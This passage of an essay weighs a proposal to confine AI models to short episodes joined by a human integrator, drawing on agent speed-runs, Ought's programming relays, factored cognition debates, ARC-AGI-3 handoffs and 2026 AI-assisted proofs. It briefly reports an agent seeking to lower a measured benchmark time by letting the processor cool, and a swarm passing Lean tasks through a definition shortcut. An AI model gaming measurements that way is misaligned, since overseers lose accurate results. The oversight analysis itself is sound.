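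| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 days | 36% | 54% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (with Prime Intellect's own agent software) | 3.6 days | 24% | 52% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.0 days | 16% | 39% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 days | 19% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3.4 days | 28% | 34% | 82% |

Unlike the agents in RE-Bench, most of these agents improved a great deal after the first day. Fable 5 was down to 3,010 steps after 24 hours and 2,726 by the end, so the later days brought as much improvement as the first, though they took nearly eight times as long. A group deciding how to spend its computing budget might reasonably have stopped several of these runs sooner.

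The comparison probably overstates the value of time a little. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising, so the table leaves out runs that had stalled. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and their winning changes all resembled ones already in the literature.

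Much of the later progress came from returning to earlier results. After adding something new, the stronger agents removed each part of their method in turn and dropped whatever no longer helped. They also retried ideas that had failed with an older version. Opus 5 set a new record by retesting one setting. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Weaker agents tended to abandon a whole family of ideas after one bad run, which was sometimes caused by a bug in their own code.

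An agent needs a record of earlier experiments to work like this, but a different agent could take over in a new episode by reading the log and starting from the best method so far. The 24-hour figures therefore show how much a project loses if all work stops after a day, which is the most it could lose here from a one-day limit on runs.

Extra time helped less in another race, to train a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Fable 5 cut the best known training time by 7.6%, from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, mainly by starting the training on shrunken images. That trick was common elsewhere in the field, but nobody had published it for this race. Two older models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not beat the record. After using about half of its 100 million tokens in its best run, Fable 5 wrote that its work was complete. When the software prompted it to continue, it looked for ways to lower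 the measured time, such as letting the processor cool before the test.

### Caps of an hour, a day and a week

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks, meaning it succeeded on about half of the tasks that take humans that long. A cap of one hour of human time per task would limit today's models to tasks of that length, though they would now complete them far more reliably. It would rule out, as single pieces of work, nearly all the longer tasks that models have learned to do since.

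A cap of one working day, or eight hours of human work, falls between the horizons of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 two months later. It would set the permitted task length back by less than a year. The cap would rule out tasks that take between a day and a week. If the November figures are right, the best models can now complete roughly half or more of these.

A cap of one working week is close to the present 50% horizon, so it would exclude only tasks that models usually fail. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, then in a little over seven months models would succeed at about half of month-long tasks, and the cap would prevent a good deal of work.

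Stopping the speed-run agents in the table after 24 hours would have lost 18% to 60% of their final improvement, and about half for the best one. A one-week limit would have affected only Fable 5. Prime Intellect did not publish scores at the one-hour mark, but an hour leaves little time for an agent that learns mainly by training models and comparing the results.

For metric-driven work, a one-day limit on running time probably loses at most about half of what the best current agent would achieve, and a one-week limit loses little. A one-hour limit could lose most of what the agent would achieve, unless later episodes build on earlier ones.

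## What is lost when a project is cut into short pieces

When a project is split into short episodes, each new worker first has to find out what earlier workers did and why. The time this takes depends on how much of the project someone must understand before adding to it. If each episode could build smoothly on the one before, even a one-hour limit would reduce productivity only a little.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

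The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained sub-tasks, each easier than the original. In its strongest form, it holds that any cognitive task can be split into pieces that take one person about ten minutes. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing the wider task, so a person working on one piece of a hard physics problem might not know that it was about physics. Most teams don't work this way; the engineers who design a car's battery, for example, know that they are helping to build a car.

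Much of the interest in the hypothesis came from iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposed approach to alignment. An AI first learns to imitate what a person can do in a short time. Copies of it then answer harder questions by passing sub-questions to one another, and the developer trains a new AI to imitate the whole group. Repeating the cycle should produce more capable systems. Starting with short tasks is attractive partly because a developer can collect thousands of examples of ten minutes' work but very few of ten years' work. The approach can compete with other kinds of AI only if a group of workers who each have a short time can do what one worker can do over a long time.

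The short-episode restriction does not depend on the strong hypothesis. Episodes can last longer than ten minutes, and the integrator, who sets the tasks and joins the results, can know the whole project and pass on any background a task needs. But if the strong hypothesis were true, little would be lost under the restriction beyond the effort of dividing the work.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

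Between September and November 2018, the non-profit research organisation Ought tried dividing work this way with people. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked for ten minutes, leaving notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had not seen any of this work before, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the answer. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

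The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started. This is weaker evidence against relays than it seems. The volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person might need, and only 25 of the relays had more than five players. Many relays probably ended because nobody took the next turn.

For ten of the problems, Ought set the time spent in relay beside an estimate of how long one person would need:

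| Problems | Time in relay | Estimated time alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved | 1,230 minutes | 255 minutes | more than 4.8 |

The ratio of 1.7 covers only the problems on which the relay succeeded. On the other six, players spent nearly five times the estimated solo time without finishing, so the true ratio must be higher. The relay might never have succeeded on some of them.

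The longest relay had 41 players. They made a lot of progress, but one line of their code set the first digit of a number incorrectly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Ten minutes was too little time to learn such a complicated problem and find the bug. A single programmer would have had time to understand both the problem and the code, and so would have been more likely to notice the mistake.

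One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything others had tried but no clear next step. Sometimes reading it took the entire turn. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific job. One puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. To reduce the reading, players also crossed out dead ends, labelled notes so that others could skip them, and used some turns to tidy the document and list what to do next.

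In one successful relay, players quickly built on each other's work. But according to a second-hand account, some relays ended when one player ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Those relays succeeded because one player could do the job alone, so they aren't evidence for dividing it.

The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not rigorously compared the two, and they could not tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was responsible. Most players took part in only a few problems, so they had little chance to develop good habits. A relay is also a poor imitation of factored cognition, because each player sees the whole problem and the players work in sequence. In 2019 Ought moved on to experiments in which people answered separate sub-questions arranged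 in a tree.

### The arithmetic of a handoff

A simple model shows how the cost of handoffs depends on episode length. If each episode lasts L minutes and the worker spends c of them catching up, then

**useful share of the work = 1 − c/L**

If each episode lasts L hours and catching up takes c of them, a project that needs W hours of productive work takes W ÷ (1 − c/L) hours in total. If catching up takes the whole episode, the project never advances.

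The relay figures give a rough value for c. On the four solved problems, the useful share was 141 ÷ 240, or 59%, which implies about four minutes of catching up in each ten-minute turn. On the six unsolved problems it was at most 21%, which implies about eight minutes or more. These values attribute all the lost time to catching up, although some of it went on bugs and repeated work. With the same catching-up times, longer episodes would waste much less:

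| Episode length | Useful share if c is 4 minutes | Useful share if c is 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60% | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 87% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 87% |
| 8 hours | 99% | 98% |

Buck Shlegeris, who invented the relay game, had expected a pattern like this. He thought ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns fairly easy. He also expected the type of work to matter. Building the visible part of a web application is often a series of obvious small jobs, and he guessed that ten-minute turns would less than double the time it took him.

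The table understates how much time short episodes lose on large projects, because catching up takes longer as a project grows. Suppose that every hour of finished work adds two minutes of reading. Reading then takes up all of a ten-minute episode once the project contains five hours of finished work, all of a one-hour episode at 30 hours, and all of an eight-hour episode at 240 hours. An integrator can postpone this by keeping the notes short, or by finding pieces of work that require little background, like the test for prime numbers.

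An AI model reads ten pages in seconds, and even 30 seconds spent reading notes is less than 1% of a one-hour run, not counting the time the integrator spends reading. But the model can recover only what someone wrote down. The previous worker may have known why an approach looked hopeless, which result seemed suspicious, or what to check next. If the notes omit this, the new worker may spend time rediscovering it, which adds to c. If the worker never rediscovers it, the work gets worse without taking longer. This second type of loss, which includes the bug that persisted through 41 players, is not counted in the formula.

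### Would identical copies avoid the problem?

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued against using divided cognitive work as a basis for aligning AI, in what he presented as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He thought a tree of short-lived workers passing questions to one another looked like an enormous bureaucracy and would fail for the same reasons real ones do. Most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, he argued, but it is hard to coordinate them and to divide a job so that they can work separately.

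Wentworth took his evidence from ordinary business. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually get a better contract than the two of them working together. He had seen the same at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with a programmer. Companies would profit greatly from a general solution to this problem, but nobody has found one.

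He accepted that some work divides well, as assembly lines show. But he doubted that people could divide every sub-problem involved in solving alignment without missing something crucial.

A researcher with experience of engineering teams explained in the discussion why such sub-problems arise. Ten people can design a better device than any one of them could, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing. Replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project, because a description of one part that seems complete leaves out something that matters elsewhere. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may show that the team misunderstood what the customer wanted. Only someone who knows about both parts can spot these solutions.

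Other participants replied that copies of an AI would differ from bureaucrats. The computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that economic theories of why firms exist and why markets sometimes work badly assume that people have different interests. Without this assumption, most of the inefficiency described in the theories would disappear. Employees have reasons to exaggerate their contributions and hide their mistakes, whereas copies of a cooperative AI could share one goal.

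Wentworth answered that information is hard to pass on even between people who want the same thing. He had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though nearly everyone shared the company's aims. Another participant described a group house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest about their exposure but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They avoided most of that work by charging each other a fixed price for infection risk, because each person could then see what an outing would cost the others.

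Rohin Shah agreed with Dai that the copies' shared aims would matter, and added that the copies could follow much more elaborate procedures than people do. A company has to train each employee, so a complicated procedure takes more work as the company grows, while a developer who uses one model throughout can work out the procedure once. Wentworth accepted this difference, but said that anyone relying on it should first test elaborate procedures on people.

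Shah also thought the relay experiment was weaker evidence against factored cognition than Wentworth supposed. Before anyone had played, he had predicted that ten-minute turns would make one hard problem take more than 50 times as long. He would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns, which fits the jump from 20% to 73% in the right-hand column of the table.

The main question is whether handoffs fail because workers have different aims or because they lack information. Identical, cooperative copies would not have conflicting aims, but a fresh copy would know only the project history recorded in its notes. The engineer's objection to leaky abstractions is about missing information, so it applies to copies too. If AI assistants are limited to short tasks, the integrator is the person most likely to see that a laser problem needs a new algorithm, but only if they understand both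 lasers and algorithms.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive success from dividing a task into very small pieces. An AI system solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves, by treating it as more than a million separate steps. In the puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. When a single model wrote out all the moves itself, leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks.

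The researchers gave each move to a new run of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model:

1. The run received the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move.
2. It returned the next move and the resulting position.
3. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since the model was often confused when it produced them.
4. It asked for further answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, and passed the winning position to the next run.

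Voting made an enormous difference. In a simplified case where the right answer competes with one wrong answer,

**chance of no mistakes = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)**

where p is the chance that a single answer is right, k is the required lead in votes and s is the number of steps. If the model gets one move in a thousand wrong, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

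In this system, smaller pieces are also cheaper. If each run made many moves, runs would agree in a vote only if their whole sequences matched exactly, which becomes unlikely as the sequences get longer. At the same error rate, the researchers' cost formula implies that pieces of 1,000 moves would cost nearly twice as much as single moves, and pieces of 10,000 moves about 15,000 times as much. The relay experiment instead supported longer pieces, because its players needed minutes to catch up and had no easy way to check each other's work.

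The puzzle's structure made it easy to divide. Every run received a correct strategy, so none had to find one. The only history a run needed was the position of the disks and the last move. Each move had one right answer, and the model rarely got the same move wrong twice. When the researchers sampled 10,000 moves twice, it never did. Even so, one move in the full puzzle took 18 rounds of voting.

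Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and plans) from execution (carrying them out), and they tested only execution. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed and voted on ways to divide a task. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, another task that people already know how to divide. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or can be divided only in ways that nobody could feasibly find. A researcher deciding whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug has no strategy to follow and may need to remember details from weeks ago. Several copies of a model could also agree on a wrong answer.

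### When forgetting helps

A fresh start can be an advantage if the record contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. When they answered without reasoning in writing first, nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

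To find out why, the researchers altered the models' records of their own earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and another mistake is a likely way to continue a record full of them.

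Hiding older turns helped considerably. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same benefit from giving a model only the current position in the Towers of Hanoi and in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. But dropping old turns is safe in these tasks only because the current total or position contains everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues note that it does not suit tasks in which early events matter later. In a research project, it might remove the record of a failed experiment along with the model's errors.

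Models that reason before answering benefit less from having their earlier answers removed. With reasoning turned on, models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Today's leading models also reason before they answer, so limiting them to short tasks probably does little to protect them from their own arithmetic mistakes.

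Self-conditioning may matter more in messier work. The researchers read through failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks and found something like it in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. A fresh run might have escaped that loop. Deciding what counts as self-conditioning in such cases is subjective, however.

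### What a model's notes leave out

Recent runs of ARC-AGI-3 come close to testing whether identical copies of an AI can hand work to one another. In this benchmark, an AI plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games and must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score reflects how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people.

GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again for every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest entries.

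OpenAI's researchers first kept the reasoning, and the model then thought for less time before each move and learned better as a game went on. Next, instead of deleting old entries, they used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. This improved the score further. With both changes, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. On one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the official software, the model completed all six levels. The published scores combine the two changes, so they do not show how much each contributed.

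OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. But François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepted the use of general settings that are open to every customer, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, then found a similar gap itself when it tested the newer GPT-6 Astra. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses, while the alternative preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

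| Reasoning setting | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved | Notes-only score as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 55% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 39% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 18% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 36% |

The same model wrote and read the notes, with the same goal, so conflicting interests can't explain why it lost at least a third of its score. This supports Wentworth's view that passing on information is hard even between workers who agree about everything. ARC Prize also describes the notes as unusually precise, with a shorthand that Astra had invented for recording positions, rules and planned moves.

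More reasoning made up for part of the loss, but at every reasoning setting, runs that relied on notes cost more than runs that preserved the reasoning. At the maximum setting, the notes-only runs cost about $26,000, compared with $17,000 with reasoning preserved. On games the model solved both ways, preserving its reasoning reduced the total text it processed by 49%. The useful share in the handoff formula was therefore about half with notes alone, even when the model eventually succeeded. The gap was also large at the setting with no reasoning, so the loss of private reasoning may not explain all of it. Part of the advantage probably came from keeping a fuller history of the game.

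The loss seems to shrink as models improve. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the score it reached with OpenAI's settings, while Astra, at its maximum setting, achieved 64%. The figures come from different sets of games, and Astra's scores with reasoning preserved were close to the 100% ceiling, which makes its loss look smaller. Still, a stronger model may be better at choosing what to write down and at reconstructing what it left out. Training a model to write more useful notes would also help, but it would lengthen the incentivised episode, as it did for Cursor's Composer.

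The notes-only scores are more relevant to a group following the short-episode restriction, because the integrator can read notes and decide what to pass on. Even ARC Prize cannot read the preserved reasoning, and carrying it from run to run would give the model the continuous private state that the restriction is meant to prevent.

ARC-AGI-3 is a much harsher test than a one-hour limit, because the standard software interrupts the model's thinking after every move. An agent that works for an hour between handoffs would have to reconstruct its understanding far less often, but at each handoff it could lose an hour's worth of understanding that it hadn't written down.

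## Science built from many small contributions

Some human research projects have relied on short contributions from the start. Their organisers could choose problems and set rules that suited passing work from one contributor to another. Several of these projects succeeded.

### The Polymath Project

In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a hard problem by posting small ideas as they occurred to people. He told participants to resist going away to polish an idea, and hoped they could find a solution without anyone having to think very hard. The resulting Polymath Project began with the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that anyone who fills a fixed fraction of the cells in a noughts-and-crosses grid of high enough dimension must fill a complete line. Mathematicians had proved it in 1991, but Gowers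 wanted a more elementary proof.

The group found one within 37 days, during which 27 people posted about 800 mathematical comments totalling 170,000 words. The average comment was about 210 words, short enough to write in minutes, but the average participant posted 30 and could remember earlier ones when writing later ones. Gowers set the initial strategy and summarised progress, while Terence Tao of UCLA ran a parallel discussion of small cases on his own blog. Participants checked arguments by reading them. Writing the proof as a paper took about seven more months.

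A later project divided its problem more neatly. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 70 million of each other, and Tao led a Polymath effort to lower that bound. Zhang's argument depended on three linked numbers. The first measured how evenly the primes spread among certain sequences. It determined the second, the number of members a particular pattern of numbers had to have. The third was the width of the narrowest such pattern. Participants could improve one number without mastering the methods behind the other two, and a public table listed the current record for each. The group lowered the bound to 4,680 within a few months. James Maynard then found a different method that gave 600, and a second round, which he joined, reached 246 in 2014.

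Other Polymath projects ended without a proof of their target theorem, including one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture (about paths along the edges of many-dimensional solids) and one on families of overlapping sets. None of these projects had a number that participants could steadily improve, though their problems may also have been harder.

The Erdős discrepancy problem is whether, in an endless sequence of +1s and −1s, the running totals of every second term, every third term and so on can all stay within some fixed limit. In 2010 participants in the project on this problem reduced it to a question about a narrower class of sequences, but the project then stalled for five years. In September 2015 a reader commented on Tao's blog that a puzzle Tao was discussing seemed related to the problem. Tao, who had taken part in 2010, combined the old reduction with new results about that class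 of sequences and proved that the totals cannot all stay within a limit.

The 2010 notes were public throughout those five years, so a fresh AI episode could have read them, but only if someone had thought to ask for them when the new results appeared.

### Twenty-two million small questions

In September 2024, Tao started the Equational Theories Project to test a form of collaboration in which participants did not need to trust one another's work. They set out to determine whether each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, implies each of the others, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 yes-or-no questions.

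A contributor could work on a single question or write a program to work on thousands. Either way, they had to submit each answer as a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. The project's software rejected proofs that failed the check, so Tao and his fellow maintainers could accept work from strangers without reading the algebra. Combining the results was largely mechanical too. If law A implies law B and law B implies law C, then A implies C, so one proof could settle many questions at once.

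Within about three weeks, fewer than a thousand questions remained. Settling the rest and checking the proofs in Lean took until April 2025. The hardest questions required new ways of constructing counterexamples. People who had followed the project for months worked these out in long online discussions. Short pieces of work quickly answered more than 99.99% of the questions, but the rest took most of the calendar time and probably most of the original thought.

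### Protein folding as a game

Researchers at the University of Washington released the protein-folding game Foldit in 2008. Players bend and twist a model of a protein on screen, and the software immediately scores each shape by its estimated energy, because natural proteins tend to settle into low-energy shapes. In 2011 the researchers gave players three weeks to work on an enzyme from a monkey virus, whose structure specialists had failed to determine for more than a decade. Players on the most successful team took turns improving one another's shapes. The researchers tested the result against X-ray measurements and found it accurate enough to work out the real structure.

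A Foldit player who takes over from another needs only the protein's current shape, much as each run in the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment needed only the position of the disks. The researchers, not the players, chose the enzyme, designed the score and interpreted the X-ray data, and they worked on the problem before and after the players' three weeks.

### Volunteers who come back

In all these projects, judging a contribution took much less effort than making it. Foldit and Lean checked contributions automatically, and a Polymath participant could read a 210-word comment in a minute. The divisions of labor that worked best were also stable. The 4,694 laws never changed, and a better value for one of Zhang's three numbers stayed useful until Maynard replaced the method. The first Polymath project had no fixed division of labor. Its participants changed approach as they went and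 relied more heavily on a few people who understood the whole discussion.

The productivity an organiser would lose by replacing the volunteers with AI episodes would depend on the project. In the Equational Theories Project, a fresh episode could receive one pair of laws and return a Lean proof, with hardly any other context needed. In the first Polymath project, a fresh episode writing the 700th comment would have to read most of the earlier ones or rely on a summary. The volunteers had already read them and kept what they learned between contributions, so they could spend ten minutes on a comment after a month of thinking about the problem.

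Volunteers also choose their own tasks. Nobody assigned the reader of Tao's blog to look for a link between two problems. An integrator could imitate this by running many episodes with an open question, such as whether a new result bears on any old project, but would then have to read the answers and decide which connections are real. This checking takes little time per useful connection if one in ten suggestions is good, but a great deal if only one in ten thousand is.

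Human projects of this kind therefore support a moderate version of the case for short episodes, in which short contributions can do a great deal of research when a few people keep the whole project in mind for months. The restriction lets people do this work but forbids a model from doing it, and a model did at least some of it in most of the large mathematical results of 2026.

### Sixty subagents and one coordinator

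In August 2026, a research version of Anthropic's Claude proved a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros of a certain kind lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are further runs of a model that receive their tasks from the main one. Their roles were very unequal:

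- two developed the key mathematical ideas
- 13 supplied ideas to those two
- 30 tried to develop new ideas and failed
- 13 checked the arguments
- two helped to write the first draft of the paper.

Much of this would fit into short episodes. A fresh run can try to refute an argument, search for counterexamples or prove a result again from scratch, and Claude's subagents did all three. The 30 subagents whose work led nowhere, half the team, could also have been separate attempts. But Claude spent a day and a half deciding which approaches to pursue and what to pass between subagents. Under the restriction, a person would have had to make those decisions. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, so the project would have needed a number theorist during the work rather than afterwards.

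The two sessions are imperfect evidence that many quick attempts are a poor substitute for sustained work. In the first, 650 quick attempts failed, and the longer effort in the second succeeded. But Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped Claude overcome its doubts about making progress, and the second session had the benefit of following the first. The successful argument combined a recent line of research with a paper from 2000, and it was compact enough for two mathematicians at Anthropic to restate in a short note for experts. Most of the long run therefore went on searching and checking, which are easier to divide into pieces than a long chain of dependent steps.

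### Ten thousand agents in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about ninety years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Staff and software joined the work at several points:

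1. Staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that flows stay smooth and others for a proof that they can break down.
2. A smaller effort, with nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours, solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
3. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the others in new prompts. The group that found the proof received guidance of this kind.

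These steps look like the integrator's job in a short-episode project. Staff also replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through, and the work continued. The new version must have inherited mostly written material, which suggests that written handoffs can support mathematics of this difficulty.

Within each group, though, the agents exchanged information without waiting for a person. Those working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages over 88 hours, or more than eight per second, and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That averages 13 million tokens each for 10,000 agents, far more than a model writes in a typical short task. An integrator could have handled the transfers between groups but could not have read the messages within them, so a restricted project would have had only a tiny fraction of that communication. Nobody has tested whether the other messages were necessary,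 and in a group of 10,000 many were probably redundant.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it only in Lean, in 17 million lines. Williams (2026) reckons in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean community confirmed the proof the next day with several independent checkers.

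Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* singles the proof out from other machine results because it seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. By contrast, most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each, according to Quanta's reporting as summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and his timeline of the main advances runs from 6 October to 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of who did what in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had the two of them combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he identified the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied dozens of surprising steps. One was to imitate a tool from an easier version of the hypothesis by building a long chain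 of transformations, whose length grows as the square root of the quantity under study. Alpöge wrote that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

In strategy, this resembles what the restriction allows, because a person chose the direction and stayed with the project throughout. But the size of the archive suggests that Alpöge could not have joined all the pieces himself. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results). That is about 20,000 a day over the 41-day timeline. Alpöge says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and a version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. He cannot have assigned and read most of those lemmas one at a time.

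Lean could have done part of the joining without any model that remembers the project. Once someone has stated a lemma precisely, a fresh run can try to prove it, and the checker can accept or reject the proof. A simple script could hand out the unproved lemmas. The difficult part is choosing hundreds of thousands of statements that fit together into a proof of the hypothesis.

Short planning episodes might also do that, each reading an outline and adding the next few statements. But running such episodes in sequence by script, with no person in between, is the kind of easy conversion into a long-horizon agent that Carlsmith worried about. Whether it breaks the restriction depends on how strictly a developer reads the rule that people join the pieces. Training matters too, because rewarding the planning episodes for the finished proof would lengthen the incentivised episode to cover the whole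 project.

### Agents told not to stop

The 2026 experiment by Gusev and Bernal Neira was much cheaper than OpenAI's, and other researchers can repeat it. It had three parts:

1. They set a scope and left the agents to choose the problems within it.
2. They gave the agents a collection of papers, which the agents had usually built themselves, along with software, computers and permission to find more.
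3. They asked for substantial, original and correct results, and said that a publishable result was a milestone rather than a reason to stop.

An agent with no memory of the work had to review each result. The two researchers also had one company's models check work done by another company's models, to make the reviews more independent. The researchers contributed no scientific ideas or corrections. They started and restarted sessions, decided when to ask for papers or formal proofs, and chose which of the agents' suggested topics to write up. The project ran on one machine with subscriptions that cost $800 a month, although the usage in the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at metered prices.

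The agents produced material for 45 potential papers, including 22 complete drafts, in five areas of optimisation and physical science. The material includes disproofs of published conjectures, some checked in Lean, but most of the claims are incremental. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had reviewed.

Short episodes were essential to the checking, because a reviewer with no memory of the work has no reason to defend an earlier mistake. The projects did not need one uninterrupted run, since agents repeatedly stopped by subscription limits could resume from a shared store of notes, code and drafts. However, the agents had to decide for themselves what to do next, and the restriction would leave those decisions to a person.

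Earlier in the year, Gusev and Bernal Neira had built several generations of tools in which a person directed the research, pointed to papers and checked each result before the work continued. None of this work got far enough to be worth judging. When they stopped directing the agents, they had results within a day, and they concluded that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait.

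This is the most direct comparison so far between a closely supervised arrangement and an unsupervised one, and it heavily favours the unsupervised one. It wasn't controlled, because the models improved over the same months and the earlier tools may have been poor. The researchers say the tools restricted and slowed the models, which is a criticism of how those tools were designed as well as of supervision. They also judged success partly by how much the agents produced, including a great deal that nobody had reviewed. A supervised project that produced a tenth as much, all of it checked, might have compared better.

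Their token use also shows how much work joining the pieces can take. They estimate that turning a set of results into a paper took more tokens than obtaining the results. They attribute part of this to their own procedure, in which five fresh reviewers checked every stage and the cycle repeated until no major issue remained. An integrator who relied on fresh episodes for writing would use a similar number of tokens.

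### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Most of these results come from mathematics, which suits short pieces of work unusually well. A mathematical statement can include all its conditions, so a worker who has never seen the project can understand exactly what to prove. The goal can also stay fixed, as the Riemann hypothesis has since 1859, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

Lean gives mathematics an exact check that few other fields can match, a point the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). The proof relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Marcus argues that such checking is hard to achieve in biology, business or robotics, so success in mathematics may not carry over to those fields.

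Even in mathematics, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes a formal statement, and somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what it should. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathlib already contained a definition that mathematicians could read. New research often needs new definitions, and agents can exploit them. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite another research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

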